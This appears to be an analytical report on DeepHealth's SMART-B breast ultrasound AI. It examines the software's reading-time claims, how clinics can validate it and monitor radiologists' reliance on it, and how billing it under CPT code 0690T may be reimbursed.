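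The 2024 FDA summary for See-Mode's thyroid product, SMART-T, has no reading times either. In February 2026, *AI assistant improves interpretation efficiency, consistency, and accuracy for thyroid ultrasound* (Monajemi, Louis and colleagues, 2026) reported that average reading time fell 38%, from 72.4 seconds unaided to 44.8 seconds aided. This is almost certainly the same study, because the number of radiologists, the number of cases and the descriptor scores all match the FDA summary. DeepHealth may likewise publish the breast timings later.

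### What the clock covers

A reader study usually leaves out parts of a normal reading, such as dictating the report and comparing the images with a mammogram or earlier scans. It also adds tasks. In See-Mode's study, radiologists reading without the software had to draw a box around each lesion and record a category and descriptors, all of which the software supplied in the aided readings.

If the measured reading time included those tasks, some of the 37% is time saved on data entry that the study required. The table uses invented timings, in seconds, to show how much this can matter. The software and the radiologist are the same in both settings.

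| Step | Study, unaided | Study, aided | Clinic, unaided | Clinic, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request, mammogram and earlier scans | – | – | 120 | 120 |
| Look at the ultrasound images | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Draw a box on each view | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Enter the category and descriptors | 20 | 0 | – | – |
| Dictate and sign the report | – | – | 50 | 25 |
| Check and correct the software's output | – | 4 | – | 4 |
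| **Total** | **70** | **44** | **210** | **189** |
| **Reduction** | | **37%** | | **10%** |

The software saves a similar amount of time in both settings, 26 seconds in the study and 21 in the clinic. The percentages differ mainly because reading takes three times as long in the clinic. The seconds saved are therefore more useful to a buyer than the percentage.

The result also depends on how carefully the radiologist checks the output. Four seconds is very little time to compare a category and five descriptors with the images. If checking took 15 seconds, the reduction would be 21% in the study and 5% in the clinic. If a study stopped timing when the draft appeared, its result would not include the time spent checking.

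### Averages, interruptions and practice

Even when researchers measure reading time the same way, they can calculate the reduction in several ways. Suppose one radiologist goes from 60 seconds to 30, a cut of 50%, and a slower one goes from 180 to 162, a cut of 10%. The average of the two percentages is 30%, but the total time falls from 240 seconds to 192, or 20%. The 20% figure is the relevant one for staffing because it reflects the total time saved.

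Something like this may explain a small discrepancy in AuntMinnie's *CAD software speeds up ABUS interpretations*. The article covers a QView-funded test of the company's software for automated breast ultrasound, in which a machine sweeps the whole breast. It reports a 33% improvement, but the average time fell from 3 minutes 30 seconds without the software to 2 minutes 24 seconds with it, which is a 31% reduction.

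Researchers also have to decide whether to remove very long readings, since a radiologist who answers the phone may leave a case open for ten minutes. In *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, researchers timed 1,945 readings by ten radiologists and dropped 111 of them, nearly 6%, as outliers. This is reasonable if interruptions caused the delays, but some readings take long because the case is difficult. Difficult cases are also the ones in which a radiologist is most likely to disagree with the software and spend time correcting it.

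Practice could also account for some of the 37%, since See-Mode has not published its reading order. In *Automated breast ultrasound interpretation times*, the least experienced of three readers became about 3 seconds faster with every ten exams.

### The best-documented comparison

BU-CAD, the predicate device, has the most detailed published timings of any similar program. In the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, TaiHao reports that BU-CAD cut reading times by about 40%. *Evaluation of physician performance using a concurrent-read artificial intelligence system* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the times in seconds for the 172 Taiwanese cases among the 628 in the reader study. Four of the paper's six authors worked for TaiHao.

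The study was well designed for measuring time. In a cross-over design, each of the 16 physicians read each case twice, at least five weeks apart, after practising on 20 other cases. A reader who was interrupted could press a key that stopped the clock and hid the images.

Average reading time fell from 30.2 seconds unaided to 18.1 with BU-CAD, a reduction of 12.0 seconds (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 15.2), or 40%. Because the interval runs from about 29% to 50% of the unaided time, this is not meaningfully different from the 37% reduction for SMART-B. Using the median reader's time instead of the mean gives a reduction of 46%, and removing 192 unusually long readings out of 5,504 gives 41%.

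The physicians saw only two images of one lesion, with no mammogram, history or earlier report, so these were not complete clinical readings. Without BU-CAD, they had to draw two boxes and enter a malignancy score, a category and five descriptors. With it, all nine entries were already on the screen. The time saved works out to 1.3 seconds per entry, so faster data entry alone could explain it. Lai and colleagues did not time the steps separately, so they cannot show whether the physicians also reached their decisions faster.

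The physicians may also have saved some of the time by accepting BU-CAD's answers too readily. In the full study of 628 cases, they described the echo pattern correctly 76.5% of the time without the program and 66.5% with it. The program's own accuracy was 66.7%. They seem to have kept its description in many cases where their own would have been better.

The table sets the published averages side by side.

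| Software | Exam | Unaided | Aided | Saved | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-B | Hand-held breast ultrasound | Not published | Not published | Not published | 37% |
| BU-CAD | Hand-held breast ultrasound | 30.2 s | 18.1 s | 12.0 s | 40% |
| SMART-T | Thyroid ultrasound | 72.4 s | 44.8 s | 27.6 s | 38% |
| QView | Automated breast ultrasound | 210 s | 144 s | 66 s | 31% |

The percentages are similar, so DeepHealth's 37% is believable as a reader-study result. But the seconds saved differ more than fivefold, so the actual time saved is still very uncertain.

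The thyroid result is less precise than its confidence interval suggests. Monajemi and colleagues give an interval of 70.8 to 74.0 seconds for the average unaided reading time. In the BU-CAD study, individual physicians' unaided averages ranged from 18.6 to 57.8 seconds. If the thyroid radiologists varied proportionally as much, a sample of 18 would estimate the average only to within about 12 seconds either way. The published interval probably accounts for variation between readings but not between radiologists, so it may not apply to a different group of radiologists. A confidence interval for SMART-B could have the same problem.

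In its FDA summary for CadAI-B Dx, BeamWorks claims "meaningful gains in reading efficiency" but gives no reading times.

### Evidence from routine work

There is less evidence from working clinics. AuntMinnie's *SIIM 2020* (2020) reported that Koios's breast software had reduced interpretation time by 49% at Liberty Hospital in Missouri, which had used it for almost a year. The result reflects ordinary practice more closely than a reader study would, but it comes from a conference report on a single hospital.

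DeepHealth cites much more data for its thyroid product. On the product page, *Thyroid Solutions*, the company claims a reduction of about 40% in dictation time, based on 22,000 exams at more than 240 RadNet sites. The source is again "Data on File". In the invented clinic timings above, dictation takes 50 of the 210 seconds of a reading, so cutting it by 40% would shorten the whole reading by only about 10%.

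According to the same page, radiologists accept more than 90% of the software's nodule descriptions unchanged. In the thyroid reader study, the software matched the experts' risk level in only 63.8% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because See-Mode chose the study cases to cover every risk level and the experts' level is itself a judgement, which unaided radiologists matched only 51.1% of the time. Even so, the gap suggests that radiologists in the clinic often accept a description they would not have chosen themselves. That saves time, but a fast reading may not have been checked well.

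Some of the largest time savings reported for AI in breast imaging come from replacing human readings, which SMART-B cannot do because a physician still has to read every exam. MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* describes a study of mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service, in which AI acted as the second reader. The number of human readings fell from 288,616 to 195,983, which the article presents as a 32.1% reduction in reading time. The number of readings fell by the same percentage, so the time saving seems to have been calculated as if every reading took equally long.

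### What 37% would mean at RadNet's scale

Axente estimates that RadNet's centres perform more than 700,000 breast ultrasound exams a year that may qualify for payment. The radiologist time saved would be:

hours saved = exams × minutes per reading × reduction ÷ 60

Assuming each reading takes 4 minutes, a 37% reduction across 700,000 readings a year would save about 17,000 hours (700,000 × 4 × 0.37 ÷ 60), the work of eight or nine full-time radiologists at 2,000 hours each. The hours saved change in direct proportion to the assumed reading time.

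| Minutes per reading | Hours saved at 37% | Hours saved at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,300 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 8,600 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 17,300 | 4,700 |
| 6 | 25,900 | 7,000 |

A rough comparison with published reading times for automated breast ultrasound suggests that four minutes is plausible, though it could easily be too high. The three readers in *Automated breast ultrasound interpretation times* averaged less than 3 minutes per exam, and those in the QView study took 3.5 minutes without the software. Automated exams contain far more images than a hand-held exam of one lump, but a diagnostic reading may involve more comparison with other tests.

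The larger problem is applying 37% to the whole 4 minutes, which gives a saving of 89 seconds per exam. That is more than three times the saving in the thyroid study and seven times that in the BU-CAD study. The total would be about 2,300 hours if SMART-B saved 12 seconds per exam, as BU-CAD did, and about 5,400 hours if it saved 27.6 seconds, as in the thyroid study.

Both totals also assume that every exam has one lesion for the software to analyse, as every case in the reader study did. There is less time to save on a normal exam because there is no lesion to describe. The software could save more time on an exam with three lesions if it sorts the images correctly.

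### Scanning time

A radiologist's reading time is separate from the time the patient spends with the sonographer. DeepHealth has said it aims to shorten scanning but has not published a result. Axente writes that the software organizes measurements and findings for the sonographer "with the aim of reducing overall exam time", and quotes McKellop, the RadNet physician, as saying that it can help reduce exam times, but neither gives a number for breast exams.

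The 30% figure sometimes given alongside See-Mode's products is for thyroid ultrasound, and its wording has changed. In June 2025, Imaging Technology News (2025) quoted Berger, RadNet's chief executive, as saying that early use at some of the company's centres had shown "up to a 30% reduction in scan time". In November, a footnote in Imaging Technology News used the term "scan slot time" instead. DeepHealth's thyroid page now advertises a "30% reduction in exam slot time", without "up to", although a quotation from Berger on the same page includes those words and refers to 12 centres.

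Scan time is how long the sonographer works with the patient, while a slot is the time the clinic sets aside in its schedule. A manager can shorten slots from 30 minutes to 21 and report a 30% reduction even if sonographers then run late or skip breaks. Shorter slots are still valuable if the scans fit into them, because the clinic can see more patients. To show that the scans fit, DeepHealth would need to publish the actual exam times before and after the change, along with any delays.

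"Up to 30%" could also be the result at the best of the 12 centres, with a much smaller average. DeepHealth has not published that average, the original slot length or results from similar centres that did not use the software. Without that comparison, some of the improvement could be due to other changes made at the same time, such as new scanners or extra staff.

Even a well-supported thyroid figure might not apply to breast exams. The software does not move the probe, so it can save the sonographer time mainly on paperwork. If a breast exam takes 30 minutes and the sonographer spends 5 of them on the worksheet, automating the worksheet entirely would shorten the exam by at most 17%. A clinic can estimate the most time it could save by measuring how long its sonographers now spend on worksheets.

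## Testing and monitoring the software in a clinic

A clinic can also use its own exams to answer questions that See-Mode's published studies leave open. It is safest to start by running the software on past exams whose outcomes the clinic knows, before any radiologist relies on the output.

### Which past exams to use

Most of the test set should be consecutive diagnostic exams, because hand-picking cases would change the mix of easy and difficult lesions, and therefore the specificity. The exams should be at least two years old, so that benign lesions without a biopsy have had the same follow-up as those in See-Mode's studies. If the exams include too few cancers, the clinic can add others, but it should use the added ones only to estimate sensitivity.

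The clinic can also collect small sets of exams for situations in which See-Mode has published no results:

- normal exams, to see how often the software marks normal tissue
- exams with two or more lesions in one breast, to see how it pairs the views
- surgical scars and non-mass lesions
- the same lesions with and without measuring marks

The images should come from all the clinic's sonographers and machines. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients and used S-Detect, Samsung's program for classifying lesions. *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* reports that S-Detect's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scanning. With so few patients, chance probably explains some of that range, but everyone scanned the same patients, so differences in scanning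 must have affected the results.

### How many cancers the test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of cancers, not the number of exams. An approximate formula is:

cancers needed = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *d*²

Here *s* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the margin of error on either side, for a 95% confidence interval. With SMART-B's published sensitivity of 94.7% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the result is 3.84 × 0.947 × 0.053 ÷ 0.05² = 77.1, so the clinic needs 78 cancer cases. It needs more if the sensitivity is lower on its own patients.

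| Margin of error | Cancers needed if sensitivity is 94.7% | Cancers needed if sensitivity is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 78 | 139 |
| ±4 points | 121 | 217 |
| ±3 points | 215 | 385 |

At a prevalence of 10%, a clinic would need about 780 consecutive lesions to get 78 cancers. The other 700 or so lesions would be enough to estimate specificity to within 4 points. The formula is rough when sensitivity is close to 100%. If the software flagged 74 of the 78 cancers, a more exact method would give an interval for sensitivity of about 88% to 98%.

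A small practice may have only 30 cancers to test the software on. Even if the software flagged all of them, its true sensitivity could be as low as 90%, since a program that misses one cancer in ten would still flag all 30 about 4% of the time. A test this small can reveal a serious failure, such as poor performance on images from a particular scanner, but it can't confirm the published sensitivity.

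The clinic should choose its pass mark before looking at the results. With 78 cancers, it could decide to investigate if the software puts nine or more in category 2 or 3. That would happen only about 2% of the time if the true sensitivity is 94.7%, but about five times in six if it is 85%, the minimum See-Mode set for its own test.

### What to record

For each lesion, the clinic should compare the software's category with the one in the signed report and with the final diagnosis. The most important cases are those in which either the software or the radiologist chose category 3 or lower and the other chose 4A or higher. Among these, cancers flagged only by the radiologist show where the software could do harm, and those flagged only by the software show where it could help. This comparison favours the radiologists somewhat, because it includes a cancer they missed only if someone found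 it later.

The clinic should also count how often the software gives the wrong side, a wrong measurement or no result. The clinic can run some exams twice to check that the output stays the same. In *Intrasystem Repeatability of S-Detect for Breast Ultrasound Classification With Identical Static Images*, Yongping, Zhou and colleagues ran S-Detect twice on images of 398 breast nodules, at least four weeks apart. S-Detect gave the same answer for 98.2% of them, and all seven changes were from benign to malignant. The operator had to place a cursor on the lesion each time, which may explain the changes. SMART-B finds the lesion itself, so a different result from the same images would suggest a fault or an unannounced update.

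After this test, the practice can run the software on current exams for a few weeks without showing anyone the output. This trial run shows whether the right images reach the software and provides a baseline for later monitoring.

### Rules for exams outside the cleared use

The clearance covers lesion analysis in diagnostic exams only, so the practice needs written rules for the rest. Some useful ones are:

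- The scheduling system sorts exams by type, and screening exams do not go to the lesion analysis.
- If an exam lacks two perpendicular views of a lesion, the radiologist grades that lesion without the software.
- Sonographers complete the standard set of images whatever category appears on the screen.
- A physician who chooses to use the analysis outside its indications records the reason, and the practice keeps those cases out of its main statistics.

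A stricter version of the third rule would hide the category from sonographers until they finish scanning. There is little evidence on whether this is necessary. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an October 2026 review, no experiment like those on mammograms has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan. Hiding the category is still a sensible precaution against incomplete scans.

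### What radiologists do when the software is wrong

A test on past exams measures how often the software is wrong, but not how often radiologists would catch its errors. Researchers have studied over-reliance on AI mainly with mammograms, by giving the people reading them a mix of right and wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists saw BI-RADS categories that they believed came from an AI system. In the main set, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

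Smaller errors can also mislead radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the wrong advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). They might have made some of these mistakes anyway, since radiologists often differ by one category without AI.

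*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on a commercial program's own errors instead of planted ones. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the program had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But on the program's 14 false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they were not simply following the program. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the program marked three areas, with scores of 10 or 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them, but SMART-B doesn't provide such a score.

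When SMART-B misses a cancer, it will usually still draw a box around the lesion but assign it category 2 or 3. The radiologist is therefore unlikely to overlook the lesion but may accept the reassuring category. At a prevalence of 10%, the software would put about 5 cancers per 1,000 lesions in those categories. If radiologists' sensitivity on these cancers fell by 32 percentage points, as in the mammography study, they would miss about 2 more per 1,000 lesions. The average gain in See-Mode's reader study already includes any such losses, but a clinic might be able to prevent some of them.

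Trainees seem to be at greater risk of being misled by wrong AI estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The cases were written descriptions, so the study tested residents' decisions, not their reading of images. The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, which may have made them easy for the advanced residents to spot.

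### Studies that found little over-reliance, or too little reliance

The best ultrasound evidence to the contrary is *Impact of Original and Artificially Improved Artificial Intelligence–based Computer-aided Diagnosis* (Bandos, Tyma and colleagues, 2021). Nine breast radiologists graded 319 lesions, 88 of them cancers, before and after seeing a program's output. Their average AUC was 0.82 and did not change significantly. The program's AUC was lower, at 0.77, so the radiologists were right not to depend on it.

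The researchers then changed the output to give fewer false alarms. The radiologists responded to its "malignant" results 42.7% of the time instead of 23.2%, and their AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.89. SMART-B flagged nearly half of the benign lesions in See-Mode's test, so radiologists may likewise start to discount its warnings, including the correct ones.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents reading mammograms changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings after seeing the AI's output. Exact agreement with experts rose only slightly, from 46.6% to 47.6%. The residents said they made about a third of the changes because they trusted the AI over their own first judgement.

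Radiologists have also relied too little on AI in real screening. In a Swedish trial of about 55,000 women, an AI program was a third reader of mammograms. According to DOTmed, doctors recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, but 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. A clinic therefore needs to look for radiologists who ignore the software as well as those who follow it too closely.

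### Whether to read before seeing the output

A practice can show the software's output as soon as the exam opens, or ask radiologists to choose a category first. In two ultrasound studies, radiologists responded more to the output when they saw it immediately.

In *Differing benefits of artificial intelligence-based computer-aided diagnosis for breast US* (2022), six radiologists read 492 lesions with the AI result shown immediately and with it shown only after their own reading. Their grades crossed the biopsy threshold, in either direction, for 15.8% of lesions with the first method and 6.2% with the second. Less experienced radiologists more readily changed their grades to follow the AI. Specificity improved with both methods, so at least some of these changes were correct.

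Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, found a clear benefit from showing the program's result with the images. Three breast radiologists read 500 lesions, and their AUCs averaged 0.75 without the program, 0.78 when its result appeared after their own reading and 0.82 when it appeared with the images. Only showing it with the images significantly improved every radiologist's AUC. Some of the researchers worked for Koios, which made the program. All three radiologists saw the result after their own reading in the first round and with the images in the next, so they may have remembered some cases.

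The program in that study had an AUC of 0.86, much better than the radiologists', so they gained by deferring to it. SMART-B's advantage seems smaller. Dividing its LROC area of 0.901 by its localization accuracy of 98.6% gives an ordinary AUC of about 0.91, compared with 0.893 for See-Mode's unaided radiologists on a smaller set of cases. If the software is only slightly better than the radiologists, they would gain less by deferring to it.

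Reading the images before seeing the AI's advice doesn't reliably protect radiologists from its errors either. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists who had already given their own reading changed a correct answer towards the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases, nearly the same rate as when they saw the advice first. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, two radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI results. They changed readings from positive to negative 66 and 102 times, and from negative to positive two and four times. Of the women they had first put in category 3 and then cleared, 25 and 29 had cancer.

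A clinic can't tell whether the software changed a radiologist's mind unless it has a record of the radiologist's initial reading. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

A reasonable compromise is to ask all radiologists to enter a provisional category before seeing the output during the first few months, and to keep doing so for trainees. This takes one click but reduces the time saved. See-Mode also intended the output to be available during the reading, so the gains in See-Mode's reader study may not fully apply. DeepHealth should be able to say whether a clinic can hide the output until the radiologist has entered a category.

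Researchers have tested two other remedies, heatmaps and displayed confidence levels. In Pesapane's experiment, heatmaps showing which areas influenced the AI cut the rates at which radiologists followed wrong advice to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the radiologists seem to have used the heatmaps last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis in which people agreed with the AI less often and took longer when it displayed low confidence. See-Mode's public summary does not list heatmaps or confidence levels among SMART-B's outputs.

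### Prospective studies of AI in breast ultrasound

A prospective study enrols patients as they come in, so cases are not selected after the diagnosis is known. Published studies of other programs give some idea of how SMART-B might perform in a clinic.

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Lesion Classification on Ultrasound*, studied S-Detect at several Chinese hospitals, with 15 radiologists who had no special expertise in breast ultrasound and 313 patients with one lesion each. *CAD improves radiologists' breast ultrasound reading performance* (Allegretto, 2023) reports that, with the program, the radiologists moved nearly four out of five lesions found on supplemental ultrasound from category 4A to 3. In See-Mode's reader study, by contrast, radiologists tended to move borderline lesions to a higher category.

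A 2025 study by Irmici and colleagues covered 226 lesions in 222 patients at a single centre. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* reports that Koios DS Breast improved diagnosis at every level of experience, most of all for the junior breast radiologist.

Sharma, Baldwin and Hendry (2026), in *Reducing Benign Breast Biopsies in Women Aged 35 Years or Younger*, examined another use of Koios's output. They asked whether a rule combining the patient's age, the clinician's grade and the AI result could have spared some younger women a biopsy, using data on 254 lesions in 240 patients at a large breast unit in Leeds, England. The team recorded the data during ordinary care in 2025 but analysed the rule afterwards, so the study tests whether the rule might be safe, not what happens when doctors follow it.

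The patients in these three studies are more like those a clinic sees than the patients in retrospective reader studies are, and in some cases decisions were made closer to the time of the scan. But none of the three randomly assigned patients to care with or without AI, so they cannot show whether AI leads to earlier diagnosis, or how many women avoid or undergo a biopsy because of it.

### RadNet's clinical validation

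Axente gives no results for RadNet's validation of the software in live clinical settings. The announcement does not describe the method and has no footnote for this work, though it has one for the reader study. The software had no US clearance at the time, so RadNet would have needed to treat its use on patients as research, which probably explains the reference to "regulated research protocols".

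The results could matter more to a buyer than the reader study, depending on what RadNet did. If radiologists signed their reports before the software ran, RadNet tested the software's accuracy but not its effect on care. If they saw the output first, RadNet should have data on biopsies and cancers. A buyer should ask DeepHealth for the protocol, the comparison group, the length of follow-up and how many cancers radiologists missed with and without the software.

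### What to track after switching it on

Screening programs monitor recall, the share of women they call back for more tests. In diagnostic ultrasound, the closest equivalents are the shares of lesions sent for follow-up (category 3) and for biopsy (4A or higher). The clinic should compare both shares with those from before it used the software.

The table gives possible limits for a hypothetical clinic that examines 300 lesions a quarter, 30 of them cancers. Before using the software, the clinic recommended biopsy for 30% of lesions. The limits in the first three rows are wide enough that random variation alone would rarely exceed them.

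| Measure | Expected in a quarter | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions in category 4A or higher in the signed report | 90 of 300 | More than 106 or fewer than 74 |
| Biopsies that find cancer | 28 of 90 | Fewer than 19 |
| Cancers that the software puts in category 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 of 30 | 5 or more |
| Cancers found within a year of a signed category 2 or 3 | Few | Any: review the images and the software's output |
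| Wrong side or measurement in a signed report | None | Any |

Quarterly figures will miss gradual or moderate changes. If the clinic had the same increases as in See-Mode's reader study, it would recommend biopsy for about 14 more lesions a quarter. The quarterly total would be 104, within the limit of 106, but the yearly total would rise from 360 to about 417, above the yearly limit of 392. The clinic should also check the running total for the year. Before deciding that the increase is a problem, it should check how many of the extra biopsies find cancer.

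The clinic should use its own data to set a limit on how often radiologists override the software. With the published sensitivity and specificity, the software would flag about 53% of this clinic's lesions. If radiologists continued to recommend biopsy for 30%, they would have to override more than 40% of the flags. A much lower override rate would mean that biopsies were rising or that the software was flagging fewer lesions than expected. The clinic should also check each radiologist's rate separately, since the average could look normal even if one radiologist accepted nearly everything and another ignored the software.

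In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends writing one line about every disagreement with the program to record where it fails in a particular department. He also warns that an accurate program can get worse over time without obvious signs. With fixed software like SMART-B, the likely causes are new scanners, sonographers or patients. The clinic can rerun a stored set of test exams after every update to detect changes in the software itself. A new scanner needs its own test cases because the stored set will not reveal problems with it.

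Missed cancers are the hardest outcomes to track because patients may go elsewhere for their next scan or biopsy. A practice will need pathology reports from local hospitals or a link to a cancer registry, and should state how many patients it could not follow.

The American College of Radiology runs a recognition program called ARCH-AI for centres that test AI software before use and monitor it afterwards. The College's Assess-AI registry lets participating sites compare their results with other sites' results, which would be especially useful to a practice that sees few cancers.

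In its clearance letter, the FDA cites the federal rules on adverse events but does not tell clinics to monitor the software's accuracy. Those rules require manufacturers, hospitals and outpatient diagnostic centres to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. A seriously delayed cancer diagnosis after a wrong output could qualify. A clinic should decide in advance who investigates such cases and who can switch off the lesion analysis during an investigation.

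## Rollout at RadNet and who pays

RadNet will probably be the largest early user of SMART-B. In July, Axente wrote that RadNet would have the software in place across its centres by the end of 2026. RadNet (2026) gave a slower timetable on its August earnings call. Sham Sokka, chief operating and technology officer of RadNet's Digital Health division, which trades as DeepHealth, expected the software to reach the major centres by the end of the year and cover RadNet's full volume of breast ultrasound in the first half of 2027. The first radiologist had already started using it.

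By early December, RadNet did not appear to have published the number of centres using the software. Byerly's (2026) summary of the third-quarter call, *RadNet Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, has no figure for breast ultrasound. News from the RSNA's annual meeting was about other products. On 1 December, GE HealthCare announced plans to work with DeepHealth on AI for X-ray machines (Imaging Technology News, *GE HealthCare, DeepHealth Expand Relationship in X-ray Imaging*, 2026). The same day, a2z Radiology AI (2026) announced that DeepHealth would offer its report-drafting software in Europe and its CT triage software in the United States.

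See-Mode's thyroid software is the best guide to how fast RadNet can roll out the breast software. RadNet bought See-Mode in June 2025, and RadNet (2025) reported on that year's third-quarter call that the thyroid software was in more than 240 centres. The breast software has about the same amount of time between its clearance and the end of 2026, but some centres were already using the thyroid software when RadNet bought the company. Installation is also only a first step. In RadNet's *RDNT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Kees Wesdorp, who heads the division, said it had not yet captured the full productivity gains or insurance payments from its clinical AI.

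### How many exams the plan covers

RadNet gave three different figures for its annual breast ultrasound volume within four months:

| 2026 | Exams a year | What RadNet said they were |
|---|---|---|
| May | Over 800,000 | Its breast ultrasounds |
| July | Over 700,000 | Exams that may be eligible for payment |
| August | About 1 million | All its breast ultrasounds at the 2026 pace (Sokka); exams that may be eligible (Wesdorp, "nearly 1 million") |

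The simplest explanation is that RadNet performs about 1 million breast ultrasounds a year and might be able to bill for the software on about 700,000 of them. Wesdorp's wording does not fit that explanation, however, and RadNet has not explained the difference between the figures or said how many of the exams are diagnostic and how many are screening.

That split matters because the FDA cleared the software to analyze lesions only in diagnostic exams. Wesdorp told investors in August that the software distinguishes negative exams from benign and suspicious findings and supports "all breast ultrasound exams, not just those with lesions". See-Mode has not published accuracy results for negative exams.

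### The billing code

American practices bill insurers with CPT codes, which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Sokka said the code for the breast software is 0690T, which RadNet also uses for the thyroid.

ACR's *CPT 2027 Anticipated Code Changes* describes two codes for "quantitative ultrasound tissue characterization (non-elastographic)", both including the interpretation and report. A practice uses 0689T when there is no diagnostic ultrasound of the same body part. When there is one, the practice adds 0690T to the bill for that exam. SMART-B analyses images from an ordinary diagnostic exam, so 0690T is the relevant code.

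Both codes were due to expire in 2027 but will now last until December 2032. A new breast ultrasound code took effect in July 2026, but it does not fit SMART-B because it is for a three-dimensional scan that measures the volume of glandular tissue.

These are Category III codes, which are temporary codes for emerging services. Their purpose is to let insurers and researchers track how often doctors use a new service. As AMA's *CPT® Category III Codes* (2026) explains, they differ from permanent Category I codes in several ways:

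- The service does not have to be in wide use or have published evidence of clinical efficacy.
- The AMA's committees do not assign it relative value units, the points from which Medicare calculates most doctors' fees.
- Each insurer decides whether to pay, and how much.
- The code generally expires after five years unless the AMA extends it or makes it permanent.

The AMA adds that it does not endorse a service by listing it. If a Category III code describes what a practice did, the practice must use that code instead of a general "unlisted procedure" code.

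### Whether a BI-RADS description is "quantitative"

The code is for "quantitative" analysis, which SMART-B may not provide. SMART-B gives descriptors and a category but no malignancy score, and the measurements in its draft report come from the sonographer. *CPT® 0690T, Under Quantitative Ultrasound Tissue Characterization*, from AAPC, an association of medical coders, describes the service as using software "to analyze tissue quantitatively". Tynbil's *Quantitative Ultrasound Tissue Analysis* (2026), a price guide, describes a service that produces a number, such as the amount of fat in the liver. If the code requires a number, Koios DS or BU-CAD would fit it better than SMART-B, because each gives a numerical result.

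Other arguments favour RadNet. The AMA (2022) published a coding example in which a practice adds 0690T to an ordinary ultrasound of a thyroid nodule, so the code is not limited to organs such as the liver. A BI-RADS category corresponds to a numerical range of cancer risk, and software has to calculate numbers from the image to assign a category. RadNet already treats the thyroid software as eligible, and that product has no separate score either.

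The closest published case is a question in the AMA's *CPT Knowledgebase* (2022) about AI that "quantitatively" characterized a lump during a limited breast ultrasound. A practice should read the AMA's answer, which is available to subscribers, before billing. Because the question already describes the analysis as quantitative, which is in doubt for SMART-B, a practice should also ask its main insurers in writing whether they accept 0690T for software that gives only descriptors and a category. If it bills without asking, an insurer could later demand the money back.

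A better-fitting code may eventually become available. In May 2026, the ACR (2026) and other radiology societies proposed new Category III codes for AI malignancy risk scores from medical images. The AMA's panel asked them to refine and resubmit the proposal. Depending on the final wording, SMART-B might not qualify for those codes either.

### What Medicare and private insurers pay

Medicare has no national price for 0689T. Coding Ahead lists its status as "Carriers Price the Code", which means the regional contractors that process Medicare claims set the amount. 0690T probably has the same status.

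A contractor can also refuse to cover a service. AuntMinnie's *NGS opens comment period for brain MRI AI noncoverage policy* reports that CGS, the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio, stopped covering AI measurement of brain MRI scans in January 2026. CGS found too little evidence that the software was valid or useful to patients, even though the FDA had cleared such products. A second contractor, NGS, has proposed a similar policy. A contractor could raise the same objection to SMART-B, whose reader study is still unpublished.

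Medicare has different rules for hospitals. According to ACR's *CMS Details SaaS Add On Code Reimbursement in CY 2023*, Medicare decided to pay hospital outpatient departments separately for certain software add-ons instead of including them in the payment for the scan. Medicare's independent advisory commission objected that separate payments undermine fixed, bundled pricing. The products the ACR names do not include breast ultrasound software, so a hospital would need to check how Medicare currently treats code 0690T.

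In *Quantitative Ultrasound for Tissue Characterization* (2025), Anthem classes the service as investigational and not medically necessary "for all indications". Tynbil reports that private insurers have typically agreed to pay about $66 for 0690T in a physician's practice and about $78 in a hospital or other facility. Both can be true because an insurer's contract may include a price for a service that its medical policy excludes. The $66 is therefore what a practice might receive for an accepted claim, not an average over all claims.

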